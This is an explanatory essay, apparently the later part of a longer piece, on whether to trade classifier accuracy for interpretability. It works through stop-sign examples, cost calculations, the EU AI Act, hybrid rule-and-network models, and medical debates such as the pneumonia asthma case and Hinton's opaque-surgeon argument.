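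Dividing both sides by c makes this easier to see:

L/c > 0.04 × N / (p × d) = 80,000

With these values of N, p and d, the rule model is worth having only if a hidden fault costs at least as much as 80,000 ordinary errors. A hidden fault costs as much as 10,000 ordinary errors in photo search, 20,000 in braking and 200,000 in the inventory, so the rule model is worth having only for the inventory. Multiplying every cost by a thousand would not change these ratios.

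Rudin, whose advice against opaque models concerns high-stakes decisions, could reply that the accuracy gap in such cases is often close to zero. The additional errors would then do almost no harm, and even a small chance of catching a fault would justify the interpretable model. That is a good reply where the gap is small, as she reports for credit scores, but the gap between the two programs here is four points.

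The inventory differs from the other two uses because a hidden fault there does damage that ordinary errors don't. Suppose a fault merely added more ordinary errors, spoiling a share s of the N decisions before anyone noticed. L would then be s × N × c, so N and c would cancel out of the inequality and leave

p × d × s > 0.04

With p at 0.1 and d at 0.5, the fault would have to spoil more than 80% of all decisions, which anyone could notice without reading the program. Readable rules are worth much more when the checks that catch ordinary errors can miss a fault, as they do in the inventory.

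### How much depends on the guesses

The value of d is especially uncertain because experiments with lay users found no consistent gain in catching errors, and none tested engineers who had weeks to study a program. The next table shows the benefit of reading the rules at different values of d.

| d | Photo search | Road-sign inventory | Automatic braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $1 | $2,000 | $100,000 |
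| 0.2 | $2 | $4,000 | $200,000 |
| 0.5 | $5 | $10,000 | $500,000 |
| 1 | $10 | $20,000 | $1 million |
| *Cost of the additional errors* | *$40* | *$4,000* | *$2 million* |

The choice of model depends on d only for the inventory, where the rule model is better if d is above 0.2 and the network is better if d is below it. In the other two uses, the network would be better even if readers always found faults in the rules and nobody ever found one in the network.

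An agency that picks the rule model for its inventory also has to pay an engineer to read it. If nobody reads it, d is zero and the agency gets 4,000 additional errors with no benefit. At d = 0.5 the rule model comes out $6,000 ahead, so the agency could spend up to that much on the engineer's time.

Readers also differ in what they find clear. In a user study in *Interactive Personalization of Classifiers for Explainability using Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Chandramouli, Zhu and Oulasvirta, 2023), each participant spent more than seven hours with an image classifier, much of it rating heat maps of the network's decisions. After each round, a program adjusted two settings of the network's training and one that controlled how the heat maps divided up the picture, to find settings that gave both high accuracy and high ratings. For every participant, it found a range of settings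 where higher ratings came with somewhat lower accuracy, and Chandramouli and colleagues report that ratings could rise significantly with little effect on accuracy. Ratings don't measure d, because people may like an explanation that doesn't help them find anything. But if people differ this much in what they find clear, a value of d measured on one group of engineers may not hold for another.

The choice of model for braking is more sensitive to p, the chance of a hidden fault. If p were 0.4 instead of 0.1, reading the rules would be worth $2 million, the same as the cost of the additional errors. A p of 0.4 isn't absurd, since 40% of the ImageNet classes that Singla and Feizi selected had at least one unit that responded to something outside the object, though much of what they found would never cause a recall.

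Better rules could also change which model is the better choice. If a rule about corners cut the accuracy gap from four points to one, the extra braking errors would cost $500,000, the same as the value of being able to read the rules at d = 0.5. A carmaker might learn more from spending a few months improving the rules than from further debate about the value of interpretability. It would have to check that the rules were still readable afterwards, because a learned corner detector would make the model partly opaque again and lower d.

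The inequality also treats a 10% chance of losing $10 million as no worse than a certain loss of $1 million. A small carmaker that couldn't survive the larger loss might reasonably consider the 10% chance worse. The rule model would become the better choice only if the carmaker counted the $10 million loss as at least $40 million.

The network is still not good enough for a car, because at 99% accuracy it would make 1,000 errors in 100,000 decisions. A sensible carmaker would reject both programs. The inequality only compares them with each other.

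### A camera that issues fines

Suppose a city mounts cameras on its patrol cars to catch drivers who don't stop at stop signs. A program decides whether each picture shows a sign, and the city mails the fines. One driver is fined because the program mistook a red jacket on a washing line for a stop sign, and she asks why she was fined.

In the three earlier uses, interpretability has a price, and enough money saved elsewhere can outweigh it. A city could run the same calculation here, but the saving would go to the city and the unexplained fine to the driver. If the city owes her a reason, it can't cancel the debt by pointing out that the network makes fewer mistakes overall. Interpretability then acts as a requirement, which changes the problem from

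minimise (cost of errors − value of interpretability), over all classifiers

to

minimise cost of errors, over the classifiers that can supply the reason owed

In the second version, no saving is large enough to buy back a classifier that can't supply a reason.

Babic and colleagues, whom Fazelpour quotes, would likewise accept a less accurate model for decisions that allocate resources if the model was interpretable. They call the lost accuracy "the price we pay for procedural fairness". A fine is similar because people care how the authority reached it as well as whether it was right.

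The requirement still does harm, in this case much of it to drivers. If half of 100,000 pictures show signs, the rule model will mistake about 4,800 jackets for signs and the network about 200. Using the rule model would therefore lead to about 4,600 more unjustified fines. Each would come with a clear explanation of the mistake, but many drivers would presumably prefer not to be fined in the first place.

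Someone who insists on a reason for every fine may therefore also want a minimum level of accuracy. If no available program meets both conditions, the city could leave the job to police officers.

The city can also give the driver a reason that doesn't come from the classifier, by sending her the photograph. She can then see why she was fined, or appeal if it shows a jacket instead of a stop sign. An officer who checked every photograph before the city sent the fine would catch most of either program's mistakes. How the program reached its answer would then matter much less, and the city could use the network.

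This works because anyone can check the answer by looking at the photograph. No photograph can show whether someone refused a loan would have repaid it, so that person can dispute only the lender's reasons. It also works only if an officer looks at each photograph. If the city issues so many fines that officers approve them without looking, the driver is again disputing a decision that only a program has made.

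### What EU law requires

The law can also require interpretability. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires systems that it classes as high-risk to be transparent enough for the organisation using them to interpret their output. The Act doesn't prescribe a type of model, so a high-risk system doesn't have to consist of rules that a person can read.

*Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a notice from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, describes two ways a system can be classed as high-risk. The system may be intended for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, in fields such as law enforcement, education and critical infrastructure. It may also be a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product.

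The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amending law that came into force in July moved the date to 2 December 2027. For products under Annex I, the date is now 2 August 2028. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities as reasons for changing the rules. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, warns that other obligations still apply despite the delay.

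The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is the best guide to how officials would classify the four uses. Its law enforcement examples place systems that check whether drivers break road safety rules, such as by speeding or running red lights, outside the entries for law enforcement and biometrics. Ignoring a stop sign isn't among the examples, but it is very similar to running a red light, so the fine camera is probably not high-risk on either ground. If so, the driver would have to base any claim to a reason on other law, such as the national rules on traffic fines.

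The inventory probably falls outside the high-risk class too. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* examples classify a system that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk because it directly affects road safety, but not one that predicts when infrastructure will need maintenance. The sign inventory is much closer to the maintenance system. Photo search doesn't resemble any of the listed fields.

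Automatic braking is the most complicated case. Under the Omnibus, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, which is what automatic braking is for. A system that only adds convenience doesn't count. But the law on approving motor vehicles falls under Section B of Annex I, and according to the Omnibus, the Act doesn't apply directly to systems under that section for most purposes. The laws for each type of product will later include corresponding requirements.

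These classifications could change. The guidelines are a draft, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that they have no formal timetable for adoption and won't be binding even when final. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. For now, the Act leaves the choice between the two programs largely to the people who use them.

### Rules for easy pictures, the network for hard ones

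A buyer doesn't have to use one program for every picture. Vernon and colleagues propose a classifier that sends easier inputs to an interpretable model and harder ones to an opaque model. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, write such a mixed system as

f(x) = rules(x) if x is in Ω, and network(x) otherwise

Here, the system's transparency is the share of inputs that belong to Ω, the set of inputs that the rules decide. It is 0 for the network alone and 1 for the rules alone.

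In the running example, the pictures can be divided between the rule model and the network. Suppose that 400 of the 500 jackets in the test have no red region, and that every sign has one. The first rule gets all 400 of those jackets right, so the rule model can classify them and leave the other 600 pictures to the network. The third rule, which covers red objects that aren't about as wide as they are tall, is nearly as safe. It applies to 52 jackets and the two signs that the rule model misses. The exact number of errors the two models make together depends on which pictures the network gets wrong.

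| Pictures that the rules decide | Transparency | Errors in 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10 |
| Those with no red region | 40% | 8 to 10 |
| Those, and red objects that are too wide or too tall | 45.4% | 8 to 12 |
| All | 100% | 50 |

A person can therefore follow 40% of the decisions without any loss of accuracy. Nearly all the loss comes from the last 546 pictures, where the object is red and about as wide as it is tall. In these invented figures, the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model depends on the picture, ranging from none on the easy ones to a great deal on the hard ones.

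A mixed system can be built in several ways. *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (2018) uses two sets of rules, one for each class, and sends any input that matches neither to the opaque model. The rules also determine which model classifies each input, so a reader can follow that step too. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) starts from an existing opaque model of any kind and looks for an interpretable one to replace it on part of the data. A company could use this to add rules to a network it had bought and couldn't change.

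Ferry and colleagues found that earlier search methods made it hard to reach a chosen level of transparency reliably. They extended CORELS, the algorithm that found the three rules for predicting re-arrest, so that the programmer can set the level in advance. The programmer can either train the opaque model first and then find rules to handle some of the cases, or find the rules first and then train the opaque model to specialise in the remaining cases. Ferry and colleagues report that their mixed systems were as accurate as the opaque model alone, and sometimes more accurate. CORELS needs yes-or-no features as input, so for pictures somebody would first have to supply features such as "has a red region".

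A mixed system can outperform the network alone because simple rules are less able to fit chance patterns in the training data. Ferry and colleagues derive an upper bound on the probability of a large error, and in their example the bound is lowest at an intermediate level of transparency. This best level falls as the opaque model becomes more flexible, because it then needs more of the data to avoid overfitting, and rises with the number of training examples. The proof assumes that some mixed system makes no errors, and the bound is loose, so they advise against reading actual levels off their curves.

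The same prices apply to a mixed system. Suppose hidden faults are spread evenly over the pictures, so that rules covering 40% of the pictures bring 40% of the benefit. In the inventory, the mixed system then gains $4,000 with no additional errors, which is less than the rule model's net gain of $6,000. In automatic braking it gains $200,000, which makes it better than either program alone. The benefit is probably smaller in practice, because a serious fault is more likely to affect the hard pictures, which the network still decides.

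The mixed system also keeps the faults of its rules. The first rule would still label a faded stop sign a jacket without passing it to the network, which might have recognised the letters. An engineer could prevent this by sending pink objects to the network as well.

The mixed system is little help for the camera used to issue fines. A person can follow 45.4% of its decisions, but these are all "jacket" answers, because the network makes every decision about objects that are red and about as wide as they are tall. The city issues a fine only when the answer is "stop sign", so it could fully explain why it hadn't fined someone but would still have to rely on the photograph for every fine it issued.

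## Arguments from medicine for each choice

The fullest dispute over opaque classifiers concerns medicine, because a wrong diagnosis, unlike a mistaken fine, often can't be undone. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 for favoring accuracy over interpretability. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard replied in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2023) that a less accurate but interpretable model can leave patients healthier.

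### London's case for accuracy

London's argument rests on three claims:

- Doctors already rely on treatments that work for reasons nobody knows.
- Where people know little about causes, careful tests of whether something works are more reliable than theories about why it should.
- A less accurate model puts patients at risk, because it misses more illnesses or sends more healthy people for tests.

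He concludes that a hospital should choose the more accurate model unless it has concrete assurance that a simpler model's benefits outweigh its errors. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models without that assurance "simply a lethal prejudice".

His examples of unexplained treatments include aspirin, which doctors prescribed for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and lithium, whose effect on mood is still hard to explain. Hatherley and colleagues accept that such cases are a powerful argument against banning opaque systems. But doctors can tolerate an unexplained drug and still have good reason to want an explanation. If they knew how lithium worked, for example, they might be able to predict which patients it would harm.

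London doubts that reading a classifier gives people the kind of knowledge they get from a drug's mechanism. A drug's mechanism is a chain of causes, while a classifier only records which features tend to occur together. He mentions a model that linked a negative cocaine test with a higher chance of returning to hospital. Someone who finds this link still doesn't know why it exists or how to keep the patient from coming back.

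Another weakness of the comparison with drugs is that an aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, while a classifier's inputs depend on local equipment and record-keeping, so a good result at one hospital may not hold at the next. London would limit each system to the tasks it has passed tests for, much as doctors prescribe a drug for particular conditions. He wants those tests to use data from varied settings and to be followed by trials that compare the system with current practice.

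In *Early Machine Learning-Based Identification of Hospitalized Patients at Low Risk*, Gyimah, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026) tested a model meant to identify pneumonia patients who are unlikely to get worse. The model is hard to interpret because it combines many small decision trees. They ran it without adjustment on records from a Boston hospital. Such a study can show whether predictions remain accurate elsewhere, but not whether patients do better when doctors use them.

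Clinical trials provide some support for London's claim about theories. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning, until trials showed that they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave people at high risk of lung cancer large doses of beta-carotene and retinol, hoping to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because more of these people were developing cancer and dying than those who didn't take the supplements.

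People who edit readable models face the same danger. A doctor who deletes a rule because it contradicts medical theory may be deleting a true pattern.

A model can also pass testing when it is right for a poor reason. The Prindle Institute (2020), an ethics centre, imagines a doctor who diagnoses tuberculosis partly because a particular X-ray machine took the scan, and people scanned by that machine more often have the disease. London's tests on varied data would probably expose this shortcut if the data included a hospital that scans everyone with the same machine. Some patients might still object to such diagnoses even if they were usually right, and the institute compares their complaint to the objection to convicting someone on statistics alone. But a patient mainly needs the right treatment, so the comparison is weaker where good tests have ruled out such shortcuts.

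### How a less accurate model could lead to better health

Hatherley and colleagues agree that less accurate models carry risks for patients. But they argue that a more accurate model doesn't necessarily make patients healthier, because doctors decide what to do with its output.

Suppose a doctor working alone makes the right decision in a share a of cases, and a model is right in a share m. If the doctor follows the model in a share f of cases, regardless of whether it is right, the share of right decisions is

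f × m + (1 − f) × a = a + f × (m − a)

In an invented example, a doctor working alone is right 75% of the time. If the doctor follows an opaque model with 90% accuracy half the time, 82.5% of decisions are correct. If the doctor instead follows a readable model with 87% accuracy 80% of the time, 84.6% are correct. At these accuracies, the readable model leads to more correct decisions whenever the doctor follows it more than 1.25 times as often as the opaque one.

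The argument therefore depends on whether doctors are more likely to follow readable models. Hatherley and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, people's tendency to reject a program's advice even after seeing it perform well. Researchers find it most often when users are experts, have seen the program make a mistake, or find the program opaque.

Only some of this evidence favours the readable model. Users of a less accurate program see more mistakes, which could put them off as much as opacity would. In the apartment-price experiments, people followed readable and hidden models about equally closely, although they weren't experts.

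Hatherley and colleagues add that designers have a reason to build interpretable systems even if doctors prefer them only out of prejudice, because a system that doctors refuse to use helps nobody. London, in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, writes that professionals routinely overestimate their own skill at diagnosis and prediction and undervalue statistical methods. If he is right, training doctors might help patients more than giving doctors a less accurate model. The argument from prejudice is a reasonable guide to what will sell now, but it would lose its force if doctors came to accept opaque models, as they accepted aspirin before anyone knew how it worked.

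Some doctors also want a program for a purpose that demands less accuracy. In one study that Hatherley and colleagues describe, some pathologists wanted it only to point out suspicious areas, which they would then examine themselves. For them, knowing why the program chose an area might matter more than how often it was right. But a program that misses a tumour can do harm if the pathologist looks less carefully at the rest of the image.

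The public seems to lean towards London's view. Participants in citizens' juries were less likely to favour interpretability over accuracy in healthcare than in other settings. But the jurors' preference is no better than the doctors' as evidence of what makes patients healthier.

Both sides could accept a trial that gives some doctors the opaque model and others the interpretable one, then compares their patients' health. London recommends trials that measure health outcomes, and Hatherley and colleagues argue that there is little evidence that even the most accurate systems benefit patients. They disagree about what a hospital should do before it has the results. London puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to give up accuracy. Hatherley and colleagues think it is often uncertain which model will help patients more, so they call a general preference for accuracy another lethal prejudice.

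A hospital might try to avoid the choice by keeping the accurate model and adding post-hoc explanations. Hatherley and colleagues object that explaining why a program gave an answer doesn't show that the answer is good. If a program highlights part of a breast scan and labels the patient high-risk, a doctor who disagrees learns which part of the scan led to the label but has little reason to change her mind.

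*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, a later article in the Hastings Center Report, replies that even an approximate explanation can improve doctors' working knowledge of a system, improve the combined accuracy of doctor and system, and help doctors justify their decisions. These benefits are possible, but the experiments with heat maps and counterfactuals had mixed results, so a hospital would need to test the explanations it planned to use.

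### The pneumonia models

Both sides of the dispute cite a 1990s project that tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which to treat at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper and his colleagues (1997) trained eight kinds of model on the records of 9,847 patients and tested them on another 4,352. The models included a neural network, a set of learned rules and a logistic regression.

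In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain why the project set aside its most accurate models, the neural networks. They compare models by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one set of records, the networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On another, the networks led by only about 0.02.

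The rule-learning program had found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. These patients did die less often in the records, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well.

The records could therefore answer one question, but the hospital needed the answer to another:

what the records show: P(death | asthma, usual care)

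what the hospital needs: P(death | asthma, treatment at home)

Suppose 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care, 25% would die if sent home, and 11% of all patients in the records die. (The first two figures are invented.) A model trained on the records would predict a 5% risk of death for asthma patients, well below average, and might recommend sending home some of the patients in most danger. The test would not reveal the problem, and learning that asthma lowers risk would even improve the model's score, because the test patients had received the same care.

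The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the inputs or retraining without asthma patients. But they couldn't tell what similar patterns the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received extra care, for example, a network might recommend against admitting them. The team chose logistic regression instead. It too had learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could correct that by changing a single weight.

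London denies that the case shows a need for interpretability. If the aim is to predict who will die under usual care, he argues, the low predicted risk for asthma patients is correct, and doctors could use such a model to find people who need more than the usual care. The mistake would be to use it for a decision that the data can't support. He adds that with full records of treatment, even a simple program would learn how dangerous asthma is for patients who don't get intensive care. That is true only if the records include enough asthma patients who didn't get intensive care, and most asthma patients did get it.

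He diagnoses the error correctly, but someone still has to notice it. A doctor who already suspected the problem could test the network by changing "asthma" from yes to no in a patient's record and checking whether the predicted risk rose. The researchers had reason to suspect asthma because they had read the rule. The case supports using interpretability to find faults nobody has thought to look for.

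Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on one of the original sets of records. It describes each patient by 46 features and adds up a score for each:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the risk of death, b is a constant, and each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one feature, such as age, affects the score. The last sum covers pairs of features, such as age and cancer. The program fits the single curves first, then adds the pairs that best account for the remaining errors. It kept ten of the 1,035 possible pairs, so the model consists of 56 graphs. A doctor can read a patient's score off each graph. For someone with a 10% risk, a fever that adds one point raises the risk to about 23%.

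The table shows how the models compared on the 4,352 test patients.

| Model | Can people read it? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Curves and pairs | Yes | 0.858 |
| Curves only | Yes | 0.854 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | No | 0.849 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 |

The comparison doesn't include a neural network. If the networks of the 1990s were about 0.02 ahead of logistic regression on these records, they would have scored roughly 0.863, slightly more than the best readable model. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract about the same work, describes the new model as equal to the best of those networks. But the networks had the smaller lead on these records, so the result doesn't show that a readable model could also have closed the gap between 0.77 and 0.86 on the other set.

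The new model had learned the asthma pattern too, and the researchers could remove it by deleting or redrawing one graph. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death. They suspect that, as with asthma, these patients may receive earlier and more aggressive treatment. Researchers on the original project hadn't recognised either pattern, even though some of their models were readable. Those models probably contained both patterns, which would mean that people missed them for years in models they could read.

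Reading the graphs also revealed that the records listed a heart rate of zero for 91% of patients, apparently because staff had entered zero for any rate they considered normal. Caruana and colleagues warn that the graphs show correlations, not causes, which is also London's concern. For instance, the model's estimate of risk jumps at about age 67, and they can't tell whether retirement, a change of insurance or chance explains it.

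In a second study, they used the same method to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The readable model matched boosted trees, with an AUC of 0.783 for each. But it had more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to work through by hand. The researchers therefore show the few terms that contribute most to one patient's risk, which could help a doctor with that patient but wouldn't reveal every fault in the model.

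The researchers on the pneumonia project continued to value accuracy. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), Cooper and his colleagues, including Caruana, write that it is important to look for models with the highest possible predictive performance.

### The opaque surgeon

*All Boxes Are Black* (2020) quotes an argument for accuracy from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. In his example, you have cancer and must choose between an AI surgeon that cures 90% of its patients but can't explain how it works and a human surgeon who cures 80%. Hinton asks whether you would want the AI surgeon to be illegal.

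Cynthia Rudin and Joanna Radin object to a similar choice between a human surgeon and a more successful robot because it assumes that the robot must be opaque. They think it may always be possible to build an interpretable model and that "we just have not been trying" (quoted by Hatherley and colleagues).

If a robot cured 90% of patients and people could follow its decisions, nobody would have a reason to choose the opaque robot with the same cure rate. The thought experiment assumes that better results require opacity, so it can't show that they do. But a patient who needs surgery this month has to choose between the surgeons available now, and should choose the opaque robot if its 90% cure rate applies to people like them.

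Even if we grant the objection, the example shows that a ban could lead to deaths. If a hospital treats 1,000 such patients a year and refuses to use the opaque robot during the two years engineers spend building a readable one, about 200 fewer people would be cured. Rudin would allow opaque models in high-stakes decisions only after someone has shown that no interpretable model is as accurate. A hospital that followed this advice would have to take into account the patients it lost during the search. It could reduce that loss by using the opaque robot in the meantime, but it might then have less incentive to finish the search.

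Hinton's example also leaves out much of what London and Hatherley and his colleagues disagree about. It gives a cure rate, which measures patients' health directly, so no doctor can spoil the result by misreading or ignoring the program's advice. It also assumes that the cure rate is correct, whereas the pneumonia researchers doubted whether a good test score would lead to good decisions once doctors began sending patients home.

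Vicki Boykis, who works with data, answered Hinton with a joke about two opaque AI surgeons that each cure 80% of patients. One runs on outdated software and the other on spreadsheet formulas. Her example illustrates that a past cure rate is a good guide only if someone maintains the system that achieved it.

The human surgeon's explanation might also be wrong, since people's accounts of their own decisions can be plausible but false. A patient who chose the human to get an explanation could therefore accept a lower chance of a cure and gain nothing.

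### Whether facts can settle the choice

Many philosophers think that facts alone can't determine how much accuracy to give up for interpretability. They rely on the argument from inductive risk, which holds that people have to judge how bad it would be to be wrong in order to decide whether evidence is strong enough to act on. For example, the threshold for answering "stop sign" depends on how many false alarms are as bad as one missed sign, which pictures alone can't determine.

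Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, a draft paper, argue that people can sometimes settle the matter without moral judgements. They call a value epistemic if it helps people form true beliefs. Accuracy does so directly, while interpretability does so indirectly, by helping people check a model's answers or detect its biases. In their view, a real trade-off must meet two conditions:

- Nobody can have both things at once.
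- The choice is hard, because each option is better in some respect and neither is clearly better overall.

If either condition fails, there is no trade-off. They think the right choice of data, model and purpose can often remove one of the conditions.

One option is to achieve both accuracy and interpretability, as Rudin recommends for tables of meaningful features. The pneumonia model built from curves and pairs is a good example. For pictures, Grote and Buchholz suggest adding expert knowledge to a neural network. They describe a model related to ProtoPNet that classifies lumps in mammograms almost as accurately as the best models. They admit that this changes what "interpretable" means, since the network is not simple.

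In other cases, accuracy matters more than interpretability. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is opaque, but researchers can treat its predictions as hypotheses to check in the laboratory. Grote and Buchholz argue that accurate prediction should come first for now because nobody is close to understanding how proteins fold.

The balance between accuracy and interpretability may also change over time. Researchers could begin with an opaque model, learn which parts of it matter, and then train a simpler model that does nearly as well. Grote and Buchholz acknowledge that nobody has yet tried this with AlphaFold. They add that the medical imaging model that wins a benchmark competition may not be the best one for a clinic.

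Grote and Buchholz reject two quicker ways to dismiss the trade-off. The first is to argue that interpretability has no value to trade, because readable models didn't improve people's decisions in some experiments. They reply that experienced users might do better than the newcomers in those experiments. The second is to argue that "interpretability" is too vague for a trade-off to make sense. They note that nobody has proved the trade-off exists, partly because the term is so hard to define, but they assume it does for the sake of argument.

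Their case is most convincing when one model is both accurate and interpretable. If a readable model is as accurate as any other, a hospital can choose it without deciding how many errors an explanation is worth. The AlphaFold example is less convincing because it still relies on a judgement about harm, even though everyone agrees on that judgement. The choice is easy only when mistakes do little harm. A wrong prediction may waste a laboratory's time, but if it injured a patient, researchers would have to weigh that harm against the value of the correct predictions.

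Choosing a model's purpose can also involve moral judgement. The pneumonia project's aim was to reduce hospital admissions without making patients worse off. Someone using the same records to find patients who needed extra care would have had no reason to remove the asthma pattern. Once the hospital has chosen a purpose, which model is right may be a factual question, but the records don't determine which purpose to choose. Grote and Buchholz accept that some cases may have no purely epistemic solution, and they offer their method partly as a way to identify those cases.

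### Which premises hold for stop signs and jackets

London's claim that testing can replace explanation is stronger for stop signs than for pneumonia. Whether a patient dies depends partly on how doctors treat them, but a car's actions don't change whether something is a stop sign. A fault like the asthma rule therefore can't arise in the same way, though a network can still rely on the sky behind the signs to recognize them. Labels are also easy to obtain, because anyone can check one at a glance.

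But people can label only the pictures they have. *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* (Sankaran, 2024) describes stickers that made object detectors classify stop signs as speed limit signs. A test on clean signs would not have revealed this weakness.

London's claim that people know too little about causes to judge a model's reasoning doesn't hold for stop signs. Engineers designed the sign, and a federal standard lists its features, so someone who reads the rule model can tell which tests belong in it and is much less likely than a doctor to delete a true pattern by mistake.

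People recognise signs without being able to explain how. Hinton makes a similar point about handwritten numbers in the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*. But people can know that a stop sign should have eight sides without knowing how their eyes find an octagon.

Hatherley and colleagues' claim that results depend on users' reactions holds only in some uses. A shop assistant who checks the pictures can accept or reject a label without an explanation. In automatic braking, nobody reviews the program's answer before the car acts on it. In the formula for the doctor, f is therefore 1, and the share of right decisions equals the program's accuracy.

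Drivers can still react by switching the system off, and they would probably abandon the rule model first because of its frequent false alarms. Their reactions would therefore favour the opaque model, whereas Hatherley and colleagues expect users' reactions in medicine to favour interpretable models.

Rudin and Radin's objection also applies, since the example doesn't show that a program has to be opaque to get 99% of these pictures right. But until someone writes and tests better rules, a buyer has to choose between the two existing programs.
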